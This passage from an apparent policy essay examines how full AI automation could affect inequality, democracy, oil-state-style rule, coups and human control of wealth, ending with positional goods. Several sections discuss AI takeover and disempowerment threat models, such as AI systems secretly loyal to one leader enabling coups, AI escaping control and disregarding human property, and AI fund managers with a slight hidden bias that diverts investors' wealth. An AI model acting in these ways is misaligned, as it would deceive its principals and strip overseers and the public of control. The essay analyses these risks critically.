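Countries that rely on cheap labour to export clothes or call-centre services would be among the worst off, because their customers could use machines at home. Imas warned Patel that rich countries might also start producing the commodities they now import. Exporters of copper or lithium are in a better position, since automation can't create new deposits. But robots could do the mining, and most of the income would go to whoever owned the mine or had the power to tax it.

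Migration could also decline. The Intelligence Curse argues that rich countries admit immigrants mainly because their work is valuable. If it lost that value, a country that paid every resident a dividend would gain nothing from a newcomer and have one more person to pay. Families who live on money from relatives abroad would lose that income. Countries might still admit some migrants because people want human carers, but a basic income paid only to citizens would make a person's country of birth matter even more than it does now.

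### People whom the machines cannot see

In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue that people in the world's poorer and less powerful regions, loosely called the Global South, could lose out long before robots can do their jobs. Banks, insurers and large buyers could let AI decide whom to deal with, and the AI would rely on records. A market trader who deals in cash has few records, so the bank's system refuses a loan. Without the loan, the trader makes fewer recorded sales and looks even riskier the next time.

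The paper describes three possible futures. In the best, expert medical advice and teaching become so cheap that it hardly matters where someone is born. In the worst, rich regions no longer need poor countries' workers or customers, only their land and minerals. Colonial powers exploited people because they needed their labour, but rich regions with automated economies could ignore people in poor countries. Lechuga López and Lara think a future between these two is most likely, with present inequalities slowly growing and informal businesses becoming cut off from the rest of the economy. Rich people in poor countries would stay connected through their capital and contacts abroad, so inequality would rise within those countries too.

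The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often AI systems turn such people away. Technology can also create records for people who had none. Imas noted that mobile banking is more common in Nigeria than in Germany because many Nigerians went straight to banking by phone. A trader who takes payments by phone has a sales history that a lender can check.

The usual advice to poor countries is to retrain workers or attract data centres. Trammell told Patel that he would prioritise buying shares in the world economy, through a national fund or subsidies for citizens who invest, though he would not give up on training. Patel doubted that a country with poor schools could become a leader in teaching people to use AI. Buying shares requires no such expertise, and if full automation raised returns to 30% a year, $100 would grow to about $19,000 in twenty years.

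Investing in a fund of listed shares works best for a poor country if AI, like electricity, enriches companies of every kind. Freely available AI models would help, because companies everywhere could use them. If a few unlisted firms keep most of the profits, the fund will miss much of the growth. The country also has to find the money to invest while it still lacks clinics and roads. Foreign governments and courts could then tax its shares or freeze them in a dispute.

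## Political power when states no longer need their people

A tax or national fund can share the gains only as long as the government wants to run it. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine doubt that governments would keep wanting to. In The Intelligence Curse, they argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. Automation would remove the first reason and could weaken the second.

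Most rich states get most of their revenue from taxes on wages and spending. To collect more, a state has to make its people more productive, so it builds schools and roads, runs fair courts and supports people who lose their jobs. It also needs people as soldiers, police and officials. People can bargain with the state because they can stop working, move abroad or refuse orders. If AI did all of this work, the state could fund itself by taxing the companies that own the machines.

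Suppose schooling a child costs the government 100 and later adds 400 to the country's output. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back 120, a gain of 20. If machines take over much of the work and schooling adds only 200, the government gets back 60 and loses 40. The country as a whole still gains, because it spends 100 to produce 200. But a ruler who cares only about revenue will stop paying for schools once the added output falls below about 333.

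A government that answers to parents would count the whole 200. It might even pay for schooling that added nothing to output, because parents want their children to be educated. The curse should therefore be strongest where people cannot vote.

If states no longer need their people, jobs that seem safe because people prefer a human could also be at risk. Most parents would rather have a human teacher, but Drago and Laine point out that somebody still has to pay the teacher's salary. A government that gained nothing from schools might stop paying it, and parents without wages couldn't afford to.

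Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to supply shares as large as these oil shares, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

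### Why rulers gave people the vote

For most of the past five thousand years, few states let ordinary people choose their rulers. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) reviews the main explanations for that change, several of which depend on rulers needing people.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote to avoid revolution. Earl Grey, the British prime minister behind the electoral reform of 1832, reportedly said that its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". A ruler could have promised people money instead, but could have broken that promise once the crowds went home and the threat of revolt passed. Extending the vote was a more believable concession because it gave people a continuing say over taxes and spending.

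Industry also made democracy less frightening to the rich. Peasants with the vote might divide up a landowner's estate, but a car factory is hard to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners benefited from public schools too, because they needed workers who could read.

The need for soldiers also helps explain why states expanded political rights. Rulers found it easier to raise large armies when they gave soldiers these rights, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. People who paid higher taxes to fund wars also demanded a vote.

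Von Knebel finds weaknesses in several of these accounts. Countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they needed NATO air support to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Schools take decades to pay off, and any one factory owner gets little of the benefit. Ideas probably mattered too. Drago and Laine accept that Enlightenment values and rising wealth helped persuade states to care for people, and AI would add to the wealth.

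If the economic and military explanations are even partly right, full automation would give elites less reason to support democracy, because they would no longer need educated workers or large armies. They would also have more to fear from elections, because most voters would depend on transfers, and a government can redistribute shares more easily than it can divide a factory. The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise* predicted that elites would stop supporting democracy for this reason. *AI's Economic Peril* (2023) describes how inequality could weaken democracy, and how weaker democracies could then pass laws that increase inequality.

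The ease of moving capital abroad would instead favor democracy. It makes the rich harder to tax, as the previous section explained, so they have less to fear from voters. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects AI know-how to be easy to move and thinks this could help democracy survive. However, the rich would tolerate elections partly because voters could not take much from them.

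Well-meaning rulers might still come under pressure from other states. Drago and Laine give an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots had bronze weapons, and they dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth spread more widely. If armies of machines win wars, a country that spends money on people could fall behind one that spends it on machines.

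How far a state falls behind by supporting its people depends on how rich it is. If an economy grew fifty times larger and its population stayed the same, giving everyone today's average income would take only 2% of its output. A ruler could easily afford that, even in an arms race. So the cost alone would not force a rich state to abandon its people, though a ruler who did not need them might do so anyway.

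### What happened in states that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their people's work, such as oil. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer. No country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960. Countries that became democratic early and stayed democratic, such as Spain and Portugal, had little or no oil. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and also found that oil is associated with less democracy, though the strength of the link varies between regions.

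Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They compared each country with its own past instead of with other countries, and found that oil had not made countries less democratic. When Lall reanalysed their data using a statistical method for filling in missing figures, the harmful effect reappeared, but only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) still considered the question unresolved.

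Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores had moved in line with those of other oil producers. Ten years after it, 33 of the 36 had become more democratic. After fifteen years, their scores on a 100-point scale had risen by an average of about 9 points relative to the trend. The rise was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980 and about 20 in the larger producers among them, a group of only six countries.

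Andersen and colleagues think that oil money lets rulers reduce demands for change by keeping taxes low and public spending high, and keep the armed forces loyal by paying them enough. This fits what happened after the peaks. Within ten years, government revenue fell by about 10% of national income. Protests increased and elections became more competitive, while violence by the state did not rise. Other events may have coincided with some of the peaks, and the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a government treats people differently when it needs their taxes.

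The effect of AI wealth on democracy may also depend on who receives it. Oil seems to have harmed democracy mainly since the 1970s, when governments began collecting the profits that had gone to foreign companies. A national AI fund could have the same effect if an unaccountable government ran it, because the ruler would no longer need taxes. Shares in citizens' own names would not give the ruler that income. If private companies kept the profits, the government would depend on those companies and might serve them ahead of voters.

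Oil states differ greatly in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and the president's small circle kept most of the money. These figures are hard to reconcile with *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which names Oman as a place where most citizens live in abject poverty.

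Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend money on the public when they face a credible threat of revolt and keep it when they feel safe. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who shares out of fear can stop when the danger has passed. AI surveillance and armed drones might remove the threat of revolt permanently.

Norway shared its oil wealth without any such threat. Its fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen. But when it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials and a critical press. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared 12 countries that had oil booms with combinations of similar countries that had not. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run, but those that were already strongly democratic did not.

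Ross concludes that oil's most reliable effect is to stop autocracies from becoming democratic, and the evidence that it destroys existing democracies is weaker, which is encouraging for today's democracies. But no oil state has been able to do without people entirely. Norway, for example, still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, and it needs its people as nurses, engineers and soldiers. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, whereas AI would keep improving.

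The comparison between AI and oil is also uncertain because Ross found no agreement on why oil has these effects or why most other minerals seem not to. If oil has them because its money goes straight to the state, AI might not resemble oil at all in a country where private companies own the technology.

### Whether rich democracies would hold

Boix is more hopeful about rich countries. Between 1800 and 2007, democracy gave way to dictatorship 69 times. Half of these breakdowns happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person (in 1996 dollars), and a third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000. None happened in countries with incomes above $10,000.

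Boix also expects elections to correct some of the damage. Politicians who ignored people harmed by AI would lose office to rivals who offered those people retraining or benefits, or who restricted the technology. This could work well in the transition years if the shock was not too sudden. Poor countries would be in more danger, because they could lose their export factories and would have less money to help those affected.

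Something other than high incomes may have protected these democracies, though, because rich countries in the twentieth century also had fairly equal incomes and needed educated workers. Boix addresses equality by citing research on every sovereign country since 1900, which found that inequality stops threatening democracy at high levels of development. There is no similar answer about workers, because nearly all the rich democracies in the record depended on them. The Gulf monarchies, which are rich but depend less on their citizens' work, have stayed authoritarian.

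Wealth may also offer less protection once a democracy has started to decline. Von Knebel cites a study by Boese and colleagues, who found that economic development helps prevent a decline but does not help stop one that has begun. Only about a fifth of the democracies that began to decline avoided a complete breakdown.

Money could weaken elections without ending them. According to Boix, the richest 0.01% of American households supplied 10 to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s. By 2012 they supplied 40%, four times as much as trade unions, which had once given about as much as these households. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that the cost of training AI has concentrated capital further and given technology companies more reason to try to influence the rules that govern them.

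People who do no paid work can still have political influence. Pensioners, for example, do well in many democracies because they vote. Trammell and Ho explain how public support for people without paid work could continue when almost nobody works. A rich person who evades tax today faces courts and inspectors funded by everyone else's taxes, so each taxpayer helps to make the others pay. Owners of machines could likewise make one another pay, though this could break down just as the philanthropy described earlier could.

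In response to fears of an AI-run economy, *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Automation does not repeal these rights, but an election removes a ruler only if soldiers, police and officials obey the winner, and machines could take those jobs too.

### How many people a ruler needs

A dictator cannot police a country alone, and may fall when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd or officials refuse to falsify a vote count. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could allow a small group to seize power, even in an established democracy, by replacing the many people whose help a coup has always required. The danger would be greatest if AI systems were loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, or if only a few people could use the most capable ones.

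Suppose a plot needs 100 officers and fails if any one of them refuses to take part. If each has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that they all go along is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

If machines do the officers' work and a plot needs only five people to control them, each with an independent 95% chance of obeying, the chance that all five obey is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Real officers watch their colleagues, so they may all refuse or all obey together. But a larger group still gives more people the opportunity to refuse.

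Officials are also a ruler's main source of information, and dictators tend to get bad information because people are afraid to tell them the truth. Boix notes that a dictator cannot easily tell sincere supporters from people who will change sides at the first opportunity. A government that used AI to read messages and follow people's movements could find its opponents early and arrest only them, which costs less than repressing everyone and provokes less anger. China had 176 million surveillance cameras in 2017. Opponents can use the same technology to organise, but Boix reports that researchers have found little evidence that digital tools have helped them bring democracy to authoritarian countries.

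Automated forces could also make coups harder. Drago and Laine point out that software could restrict a machine army more strictly than custom restricts human soldiers. For example, armed drones might refuse to operate inside the country unless both the legislature and a court had approved. Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier or harder on balance. Much would depend on who could change the software and whether the machines reliably obeyed anyone, which the next section considers.

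### Power through disruption

People who produce nothing can still disrupt production by blocking roads, occupying buildings or damaging power lines. They may not need to be able to defeat the state, because a ruler might prefer concessions if putting down a revolt would be expensive enough. Some researchers expect autonomous weapons to spread to groups outside governments, which would give rulers another reason to keep people content but would also arm terrorists.

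This is a worse form of bargaining power than the ability to strike. Strikers withhold something their employer needs and can return to work as soon as they reach an agreement. People who destroy a data centre may destroy the source of their own income, and they give the state a reason to use force. A small, violent group can also do great damage, so disruption does not favour majorities the way elections and mass strikes do. The threat would give people little leverage if the state could detect attacks in advance or rebuild quickly with robots. The kill switches described in the previous section are meant to give people a lawful, less destructive way to stop the machines.

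During the transition, workers may have more power to disrupt the economy than they have ever had. If an economy that relied on AI still needed human electricians to keep its data centres running, a strike by a few thousand of them could halt far more production than a similar strike today. Their leverage would grow with the economy, then disappear once robots could do the job. They might also use it only for themselves, because a small group with scarce skills can bargain for high pay without asking for anything for anyone else.

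### What to settle while people still have leverage

Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote suggests that people could use their leverage, while it lasts, to secure rights and assets they could defend for themselves after full automation. These would be worth more than a promise of a generous basic income.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to. An early law would help because companies would develop under it and people would come to expect the money, but a later government could quickly repeal it. Trammell and Ho argue more broadly that technology will create new ways of giving people control over machines, but that political conditions may eventually start to rule out those methods.

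The table compares steps governments could take in time with changes that would be hard to undo. Boix proposed the limits on donations, the competition law and the independent data boards.

| Source of power | What governments could settle early | What would be hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Requiring several independent bodies to approve the use of armed machines against citizens | One leader's sole command of an automated army and police force |
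| Ownership | Wide ownership of shares, and competition law that stops a few firms from taking over | A small group of owners who can outspend every political party |
| Information | Independent boards to supervise how states and companies use personal data | Surveillance that finds opponents before they can organise |
| Elections | Limits on campaign donations | The end of free elections, if rulers no longer need anyone's cooperation |

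Control of the armed machines is probably the most urgent of these issues. Voters can correct a bad tax law at the next election, and a government can break up a company that has grown too powerful, but both remedies depend on armed forces that obey the law.

Drago and Laine do not expect laws alone to withstand strong incentives for long. They want developers to build technology that keeps people economically useful, so that states still have a reason to invest in them. This could lengthen the transition and give people more time to bargain. It would help much less once machines could do everything more cheaply than people. People would then have to rely on what they already owned and on whoever controlled the machines.

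Citizens of democracies can press for such rules now. In an autocracy, people would first have to win a say in government, and the record of oil states suggests this becomes harder as the ruler depends less on the people's work for income.

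## Whether people stay in control of wealth that AI manages

A share in a company gives its owner a vote, a claim on dividends and the right to sue managers who steal. These rights are worth something only if the courts work and the records are accurate. Trammell and Patel's forecast that the richest people will end up owning nearly everything assumes that both conditions will still hold when AI runs the companies and keeps the records. If they don't, human owners as a class could lose control of their wealth, and the inequality among them would matter much less.

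### What economists leave unchanged

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit (2026) argues that economists who model the world after AGI change a few numbers but keep today's institutions, and gives Trammell and Patel's essay as one example.

Economic models usually assume that only people consume. If AI systems owned capital and spent it on their own goals, that spending would be consumption too, and the economy could grow enormously without making any person better off. Models also separate capital, which people own, from labour, which nobody can own. AI systems could multiply like machines but learn and make decisions like workers, and they might own themselves.

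Most models take property rights as given. Kulveit points out that in practice, owning something often means having a row in a database run by a state or a company. The row has value because the state has a monopoly on force, can detect violations and is willing to act against them.

Kulveit calculates that a forecast that depends on ten assumptions of this kind, each with a 60% chance of being right, has a 0.6% chance of holding (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006). That figure is too low if the assumptions tend to be right or wrong together. A state that still answered to its people would probably protect their shares, tax AI companies and limit what AI could own, so several of the ten might really be one assumption. If all ten depended on the same thing, the chance would be 60%. Still, a forecast that is wrong about who holds power will fail even if its mathematics is correct. An economist who commented on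 Kulveit's essay largely agreed and complained that journals make it very hard to publish models that depart from the usual assumptions.

### Whether AI would honour a share certificate

Some critics think it absurd to expect that AI shares will buy galaxies. The Aztecs had gold, but the Spanish had more military power and took it. A superintelligence with its own goals would have even less reason to respect humans' shareholdings. A chief executive whose AI obeyed only him might also refuse to leave if the board dismissed him. Even a benevolent AI that cared about everyone might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge.

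If AI escapes human control, this argument is hard to answer. It is weaker if developers succeed in training AI to follow published rules, including rules against breaking the law. Anyone who wanted to rewrite those rules to seize other people's property would have to get past safety staff, shareholders and government officials, many of whom own property themselves. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay later reworked for The Intelligence Curse, predicts that AI that replaces labour will entrench existing powers. People who physically control factories and data centres might be much safer than people who own a few shares in them.

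### How ownership could become empty

People could also lose control of their wealth without anyone breaking the law. If an owner had an AI adviser too capable for them to evaluate, they might still own the wealth but have little control over it. Kulveit compares people dealing with such AI to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. Parents can usually change what a child wants, often just by explaining the consequences or offering something new. The law protects children from some kinds of influence, and adults might need similar protection from AI.

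A slight bias in an AI manager would be enough to divert much of an investor's wealth over time. Suppose a fund could earn 12% a year, but its AI manager gives other AI-run firms slightly generous terms, so the investor earns 10%. After 50 years, the investor has only 41% of what an unbiased manager would have produced, but may never suspect anything because the investment has still grown to 117 times its original value. Today, investors can compare a manager's results with the market average. If AI with the same bias managed every fund, that comparison wouldn't reveal the problem, because the average would be biased too. A second AI could check the first, but only if it had different faults.

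Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Owners also need records they can trust, because if anyone could forge documents, voices and video, a shareholder might be unable to prove that the shares existed.

Some organisations might have no human beneficiaries. In an example from the debate over Trammell and Patel's essay, a rich philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI in charge, because people would be less reliable guardians. The foundation keeps the rights to its discoveries and reinvests the income. It does what its founder wanted, but nobody receives the money or can redirect it, even if the founder changes their mind. It would also outgrow similar firms that paid dividends.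 A minimum spending rule would not help people much if the foundation spent the money on computing from other AI-run firms.

Lawmakers might also adapt the law to AI systems, which would do most of the business. If most shareholders used AI that could read a merger proposal in a second, companies might ask to shorten the notice period from weeks to minutes. They might write contracts in a form only machines could read, and AI judges might settle a dispute before a person had found a lawyer. Each change would save time and money, but human shareholders would be too slow to use their rights, even though they would keep all of them.

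Outsiders might also be unable to invest in the fastest-growing part of the economy. Index funds work because large companies last for years and list their shares. AI systems might set up firms that exist for a week, trade mainly with one another and never need outside investors. Suppose people own 99% of the economy at first, and their part grows by 5% a year. The other 1% belongs to AI-run organisations like the science foundation and grows by 30% a year. The two parts are the same size after about 22 years. After 43 years, people are eight times richer and nobody has taken anything from them, but they own only 1% of the economy.

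### How economy, culture and state could fail together

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control step by step, without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they depended on people. Firms and governments needed people to run them, and ideas spread only when people repeated them. AI could take over much of what people do in all three.

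When one of these systems goes wrong, people usually use another to correct it. For example, voters can make a government regulate a harmful industry, and writers and protesters can shame a government into changing course. Correcting one system with another gets harder if all three systems depend less on people at the same time.

In one hypothetical case, a parliament considers a bill that would make AI-run firms pay a quarter of their profits to human shareholders. The firms fund a campaign against it. AI systems write most of the news, and many voters discuss politics mainly with an AI companion that one of the firms supplies. Officials' own AI advisers correctly forecast that the bill would slow growth and reduce tax revenue. Parliament rejects the bill. The firms grow, so they have more to spend on opposing a similar bill ten years later.

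Each step is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong their combined effect would be. AI could also help people resist. A voter could ask an independent AI to explain the bill, and a small campaign group could afford research that only large companies can buy today. Because the losses would be gradual, people would have time to notice dividends shrinking relative to profits.

Whether these shareholders would lose out depends partly on what they need power for. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise would not. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form relationships. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

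The people who own 1% of the economy but are eight times richer could still build good lives, so they would not be incapacitated. But they would be largely disenfranchised, because other parties would decide what the economy built. Today's small shareholders also have little influence over what gets built, but other humans make those decisions, and voters can regulate them. Bales writes mainly about AI systems that seize power, and finds that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI. He also mentions that the world could become too complex for people to understand and shape.

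### Why people might keep their property

Property rights have often lasted long after anyone needed the owners. The Grosvenor family acquired farmland west of London through a marriage in 1677 and still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia. The law also protects the property of babies and of people with severe dementia, who cannot work or defend it themselves. Most shareholders already know very little about the companies they own.

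Many other owners have lost their land. Revolutionaries in France and Russia took aristocrats' land, and colonial powers took land from people all over the world. The Grosvenors kept theirs partly because the people who could have taken it lived under the same law and relied on that law to protect their own property. Colonial settlers had their own legal system, so they could respect one another's property while ignoring everyone else's. Human owners would therefore be safer if AI systems used human courts and contracts than if they developed a separate system.

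AI systems might have good reasons to keep the existing law. If there were many of them with different goals, they would need some way to make deals and settle disputes, and human law would already be there. They would also have to consider being replaced by better models, because an AI that helped to establish that the strong may take from the weak could later lose its own property in the same way. But AI systems might find other ways to trust one another, such as inspecting each other's code, and then they would not need human law for that.

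If the law does hold, even a tiny share could be worth a lot. If the economy grew a million-fold and people's share of it fell to 0.1%, they would together own a thousand times as much as they do now. However, this wealth would buy less of anything that AI-run firms were also buying. If those firms bid up the price of land and energy a thousand-fold, people could afford no more of either than before, although they could have all the films and medicines they liked. Homeowners would be better protected than renters.

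### Letting AI systems own property

Today, AI systems are legally property and can't own anything themselves. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* proposes giving human-level AI the right to own property, make contracts and be free from threats and harm. Windfall Trust expects such AI to have some goals its developers did not intend, so it would work harder and invent more if it could keep part of what it earned. It could also choose the most valuable work, whereas an owner might stop it from working for a competitor. If an AI had its own money, people could hold it to its contracts and sue it for any damage it caused.

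The evidence comes from human labour. One study found that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18%. After Soviet collectivisation, the roughly 3% of farmland that stayed private produced 40 to 60% of the country's food. It is unclear how much this tells us about AI, because a developer can retrain a model that works badly, whereas a landlord could not change what a serf wanted. Windfall Trust replies that fixing these problems through control would be difficult, partly because AI is harder to monitor and punish than people.

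An obvious objection is that AI systems would come to own nearly everything. They could work without sleep and reinvest almost all their income. Windfall Trust gives an example in which AI systems consume half of all resources, but people still gain once the economy is more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. More generally, if AI systems take a share s of the economy, people break even when it is

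1/(1 − s)

times as large. For a share of 90%, the economy has to be ten times as large, and for 99%, a hundred times. Half is a generous assumption, because nothing in the proposal stops the share from rising.

Windfall Trust proposes taxing large fortunes and redistributing them, whether people or AI systems own them. But AI systems that owned most of the economy could be much better than any government at finding loopholes, and they could pay for campaigns to lower the tax. The proposal would still benefit human owners by giving AI systems a reason to defend property law. A government could try to keep this benefit and limit the danger by capping from the start how much AI systems may own.

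### The dispute of November 2026

In autumn 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue publicly about how much humanity should hand over to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society, and he urged them to reject it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people shared this view because they thought the change was inevitable, not because they thought it was good.

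Others think a handover could be good, a view that critics call "handoverism". Teslo (2026) objects in *Handing over humanity* that even the hopeful versions of this view leave people comfortable but no longer in charge, and do not explain how most of humanity would consent.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (25 November 2026), Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to driverless cars. They argue that once AI clearly prevents more deaths than people do, refusing to let it take over would be irrational.

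Mills also listed earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they make them less well. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

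Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026), he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but said his view was mixed on letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that AI's role in building new AI might need limits, and that some uses of AI might have to slow down or stop to give people time to adapt to job losses. Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks on the subject.

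His rivals' stated positions were similar. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Musk was more fatalistic and repeated his prediction that people will become "like pet Labradors", although he supports linking brains to computers so that people can keep up. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him about the slogans.

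OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. They argued that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

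Not everyone accepted these assurances. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements, but thinks no AI company has a workable plan for building superintelligence and keeping people in charge. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has suggested using trustworthy AI to monitor and contain other AI. Mowshowitz says this would also require capping the pace of progress, and that Barak does not know how to set the cap. The only alternative Mowshowitz knows of that is less bad than a handover is not building superintelligence.

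Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is hard to apply to wealth. Managing one pension fund is a task, like designing a drug. But if AI managed nearly every fund, it would decide which industries grew and what they built, which is close to governing. Savers could bring this about by each choosing the manager with the best returns, without anyone voting to hand over control.

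## Status and ambition when talent no longer wins

Even if people keep control of their wealth and share it well enough that nobody is poor, they will still want some things that machines can't make more of. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as food, which people have regardless of how their neighbours live, from relative needs, which people have only because they want to feel superior to others. He thought a rich society could soon satisfy the absolute needs but perhaps never the relative ones, because when everyone gets richer, it takes more to stand out.

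### What growth cannot supply

The economist Fred Hirsch built a theory on this distinction in *Social Limits to Growth*. Factories can make more and more material goods, but the supply of positional goods can't grow in the same way. *Note Biografiche*, by Hirsch's sons Donald and Philip, quotes a definition of positional goods as those that are scarce by nature or social custom, or that get worse as more people use them. For example, a country has only one chief justice, and a quiet beach stops being quiet when everyone goes there. In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* (1976), Hirsch argued that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership.

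Suppose a thousand families each want one of ten beach houses. The eleventh-highest bidder would pay up to $2 million, so the ten highest bidders get the houses for slightly more than that. Then every family's income rises a hundredfold. If each is still willing to spend the same share of its income on a house, the eleventh family would now pay up to $200 million, and the same ten families get the houses for slightly more than that. The other 990 families still don't get one, despite their higher incomes.

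Families whose wealth grows more slowly than other people's would lose ground. In the earlier example of two families living on investments, the poorer one became eleven times richer over 50 years and the richer one about 169 times richer. If the price of beach houses kept pace with the richer family's wealth, the poorer family could buy only about a fifteenth as many beach houses as at the start.

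Fred Hirsch compared this kind of competition to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016) takes its title from this image. Donald Hirsch applied the comparison to work, arguing that once most couples have two incomes, they compete for houses in good areas, and a woman who would rather stay at home may have to take a job to keep up.

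Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders*, rejected the claim that growth only raises the price of scarce positional goods. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods are limited but finds Hirsch needlessly pessimistic. Technology can make some of these goods less scarce. For example, robots could build artificial islands with miles of new beach. People who want different things also don't have to outbid one another. But technology can't make high rank less scarce, because only a tenth of the population can be in the top tenth.

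### How much people care about rank

A survey quoted on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, asked people to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. A third chose the lower income and higher rank. When all the incomes were four times as large, 48% chose the higher rank, which suggests that rank matters more to people who already have enough.

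Such answers have no consequences for the people who give them, though. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that people's real decisions show they care about what they can buy, not their rank. The answers also depend on which good people are asked about. In Sweden, people cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but not about relative leisure or car safety, according to the surveys collected in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*. That is fairly good news for a fully automated society, which would have plenty of leisure.

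Researchers have also looked for envy in data on happiness. *Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2004) used surveys of the same Americans in 1987–88 and 1992–94 to compare their happiness with average earnings in their local area, which typically had about 150,000 people. In the simplest calculation, doubling a household's income went with a rise of about 0.14 points on a seven-point happiness scale, and doubling the neighbours' earnings went with a fall of about the same size. If everyone's income doubled, the two effects would roughly cancel out. The link with neighbours' earnings was stronger among people who spent time with their neighbours. It was no different for renters and owners, so house prices probably don't explain it.

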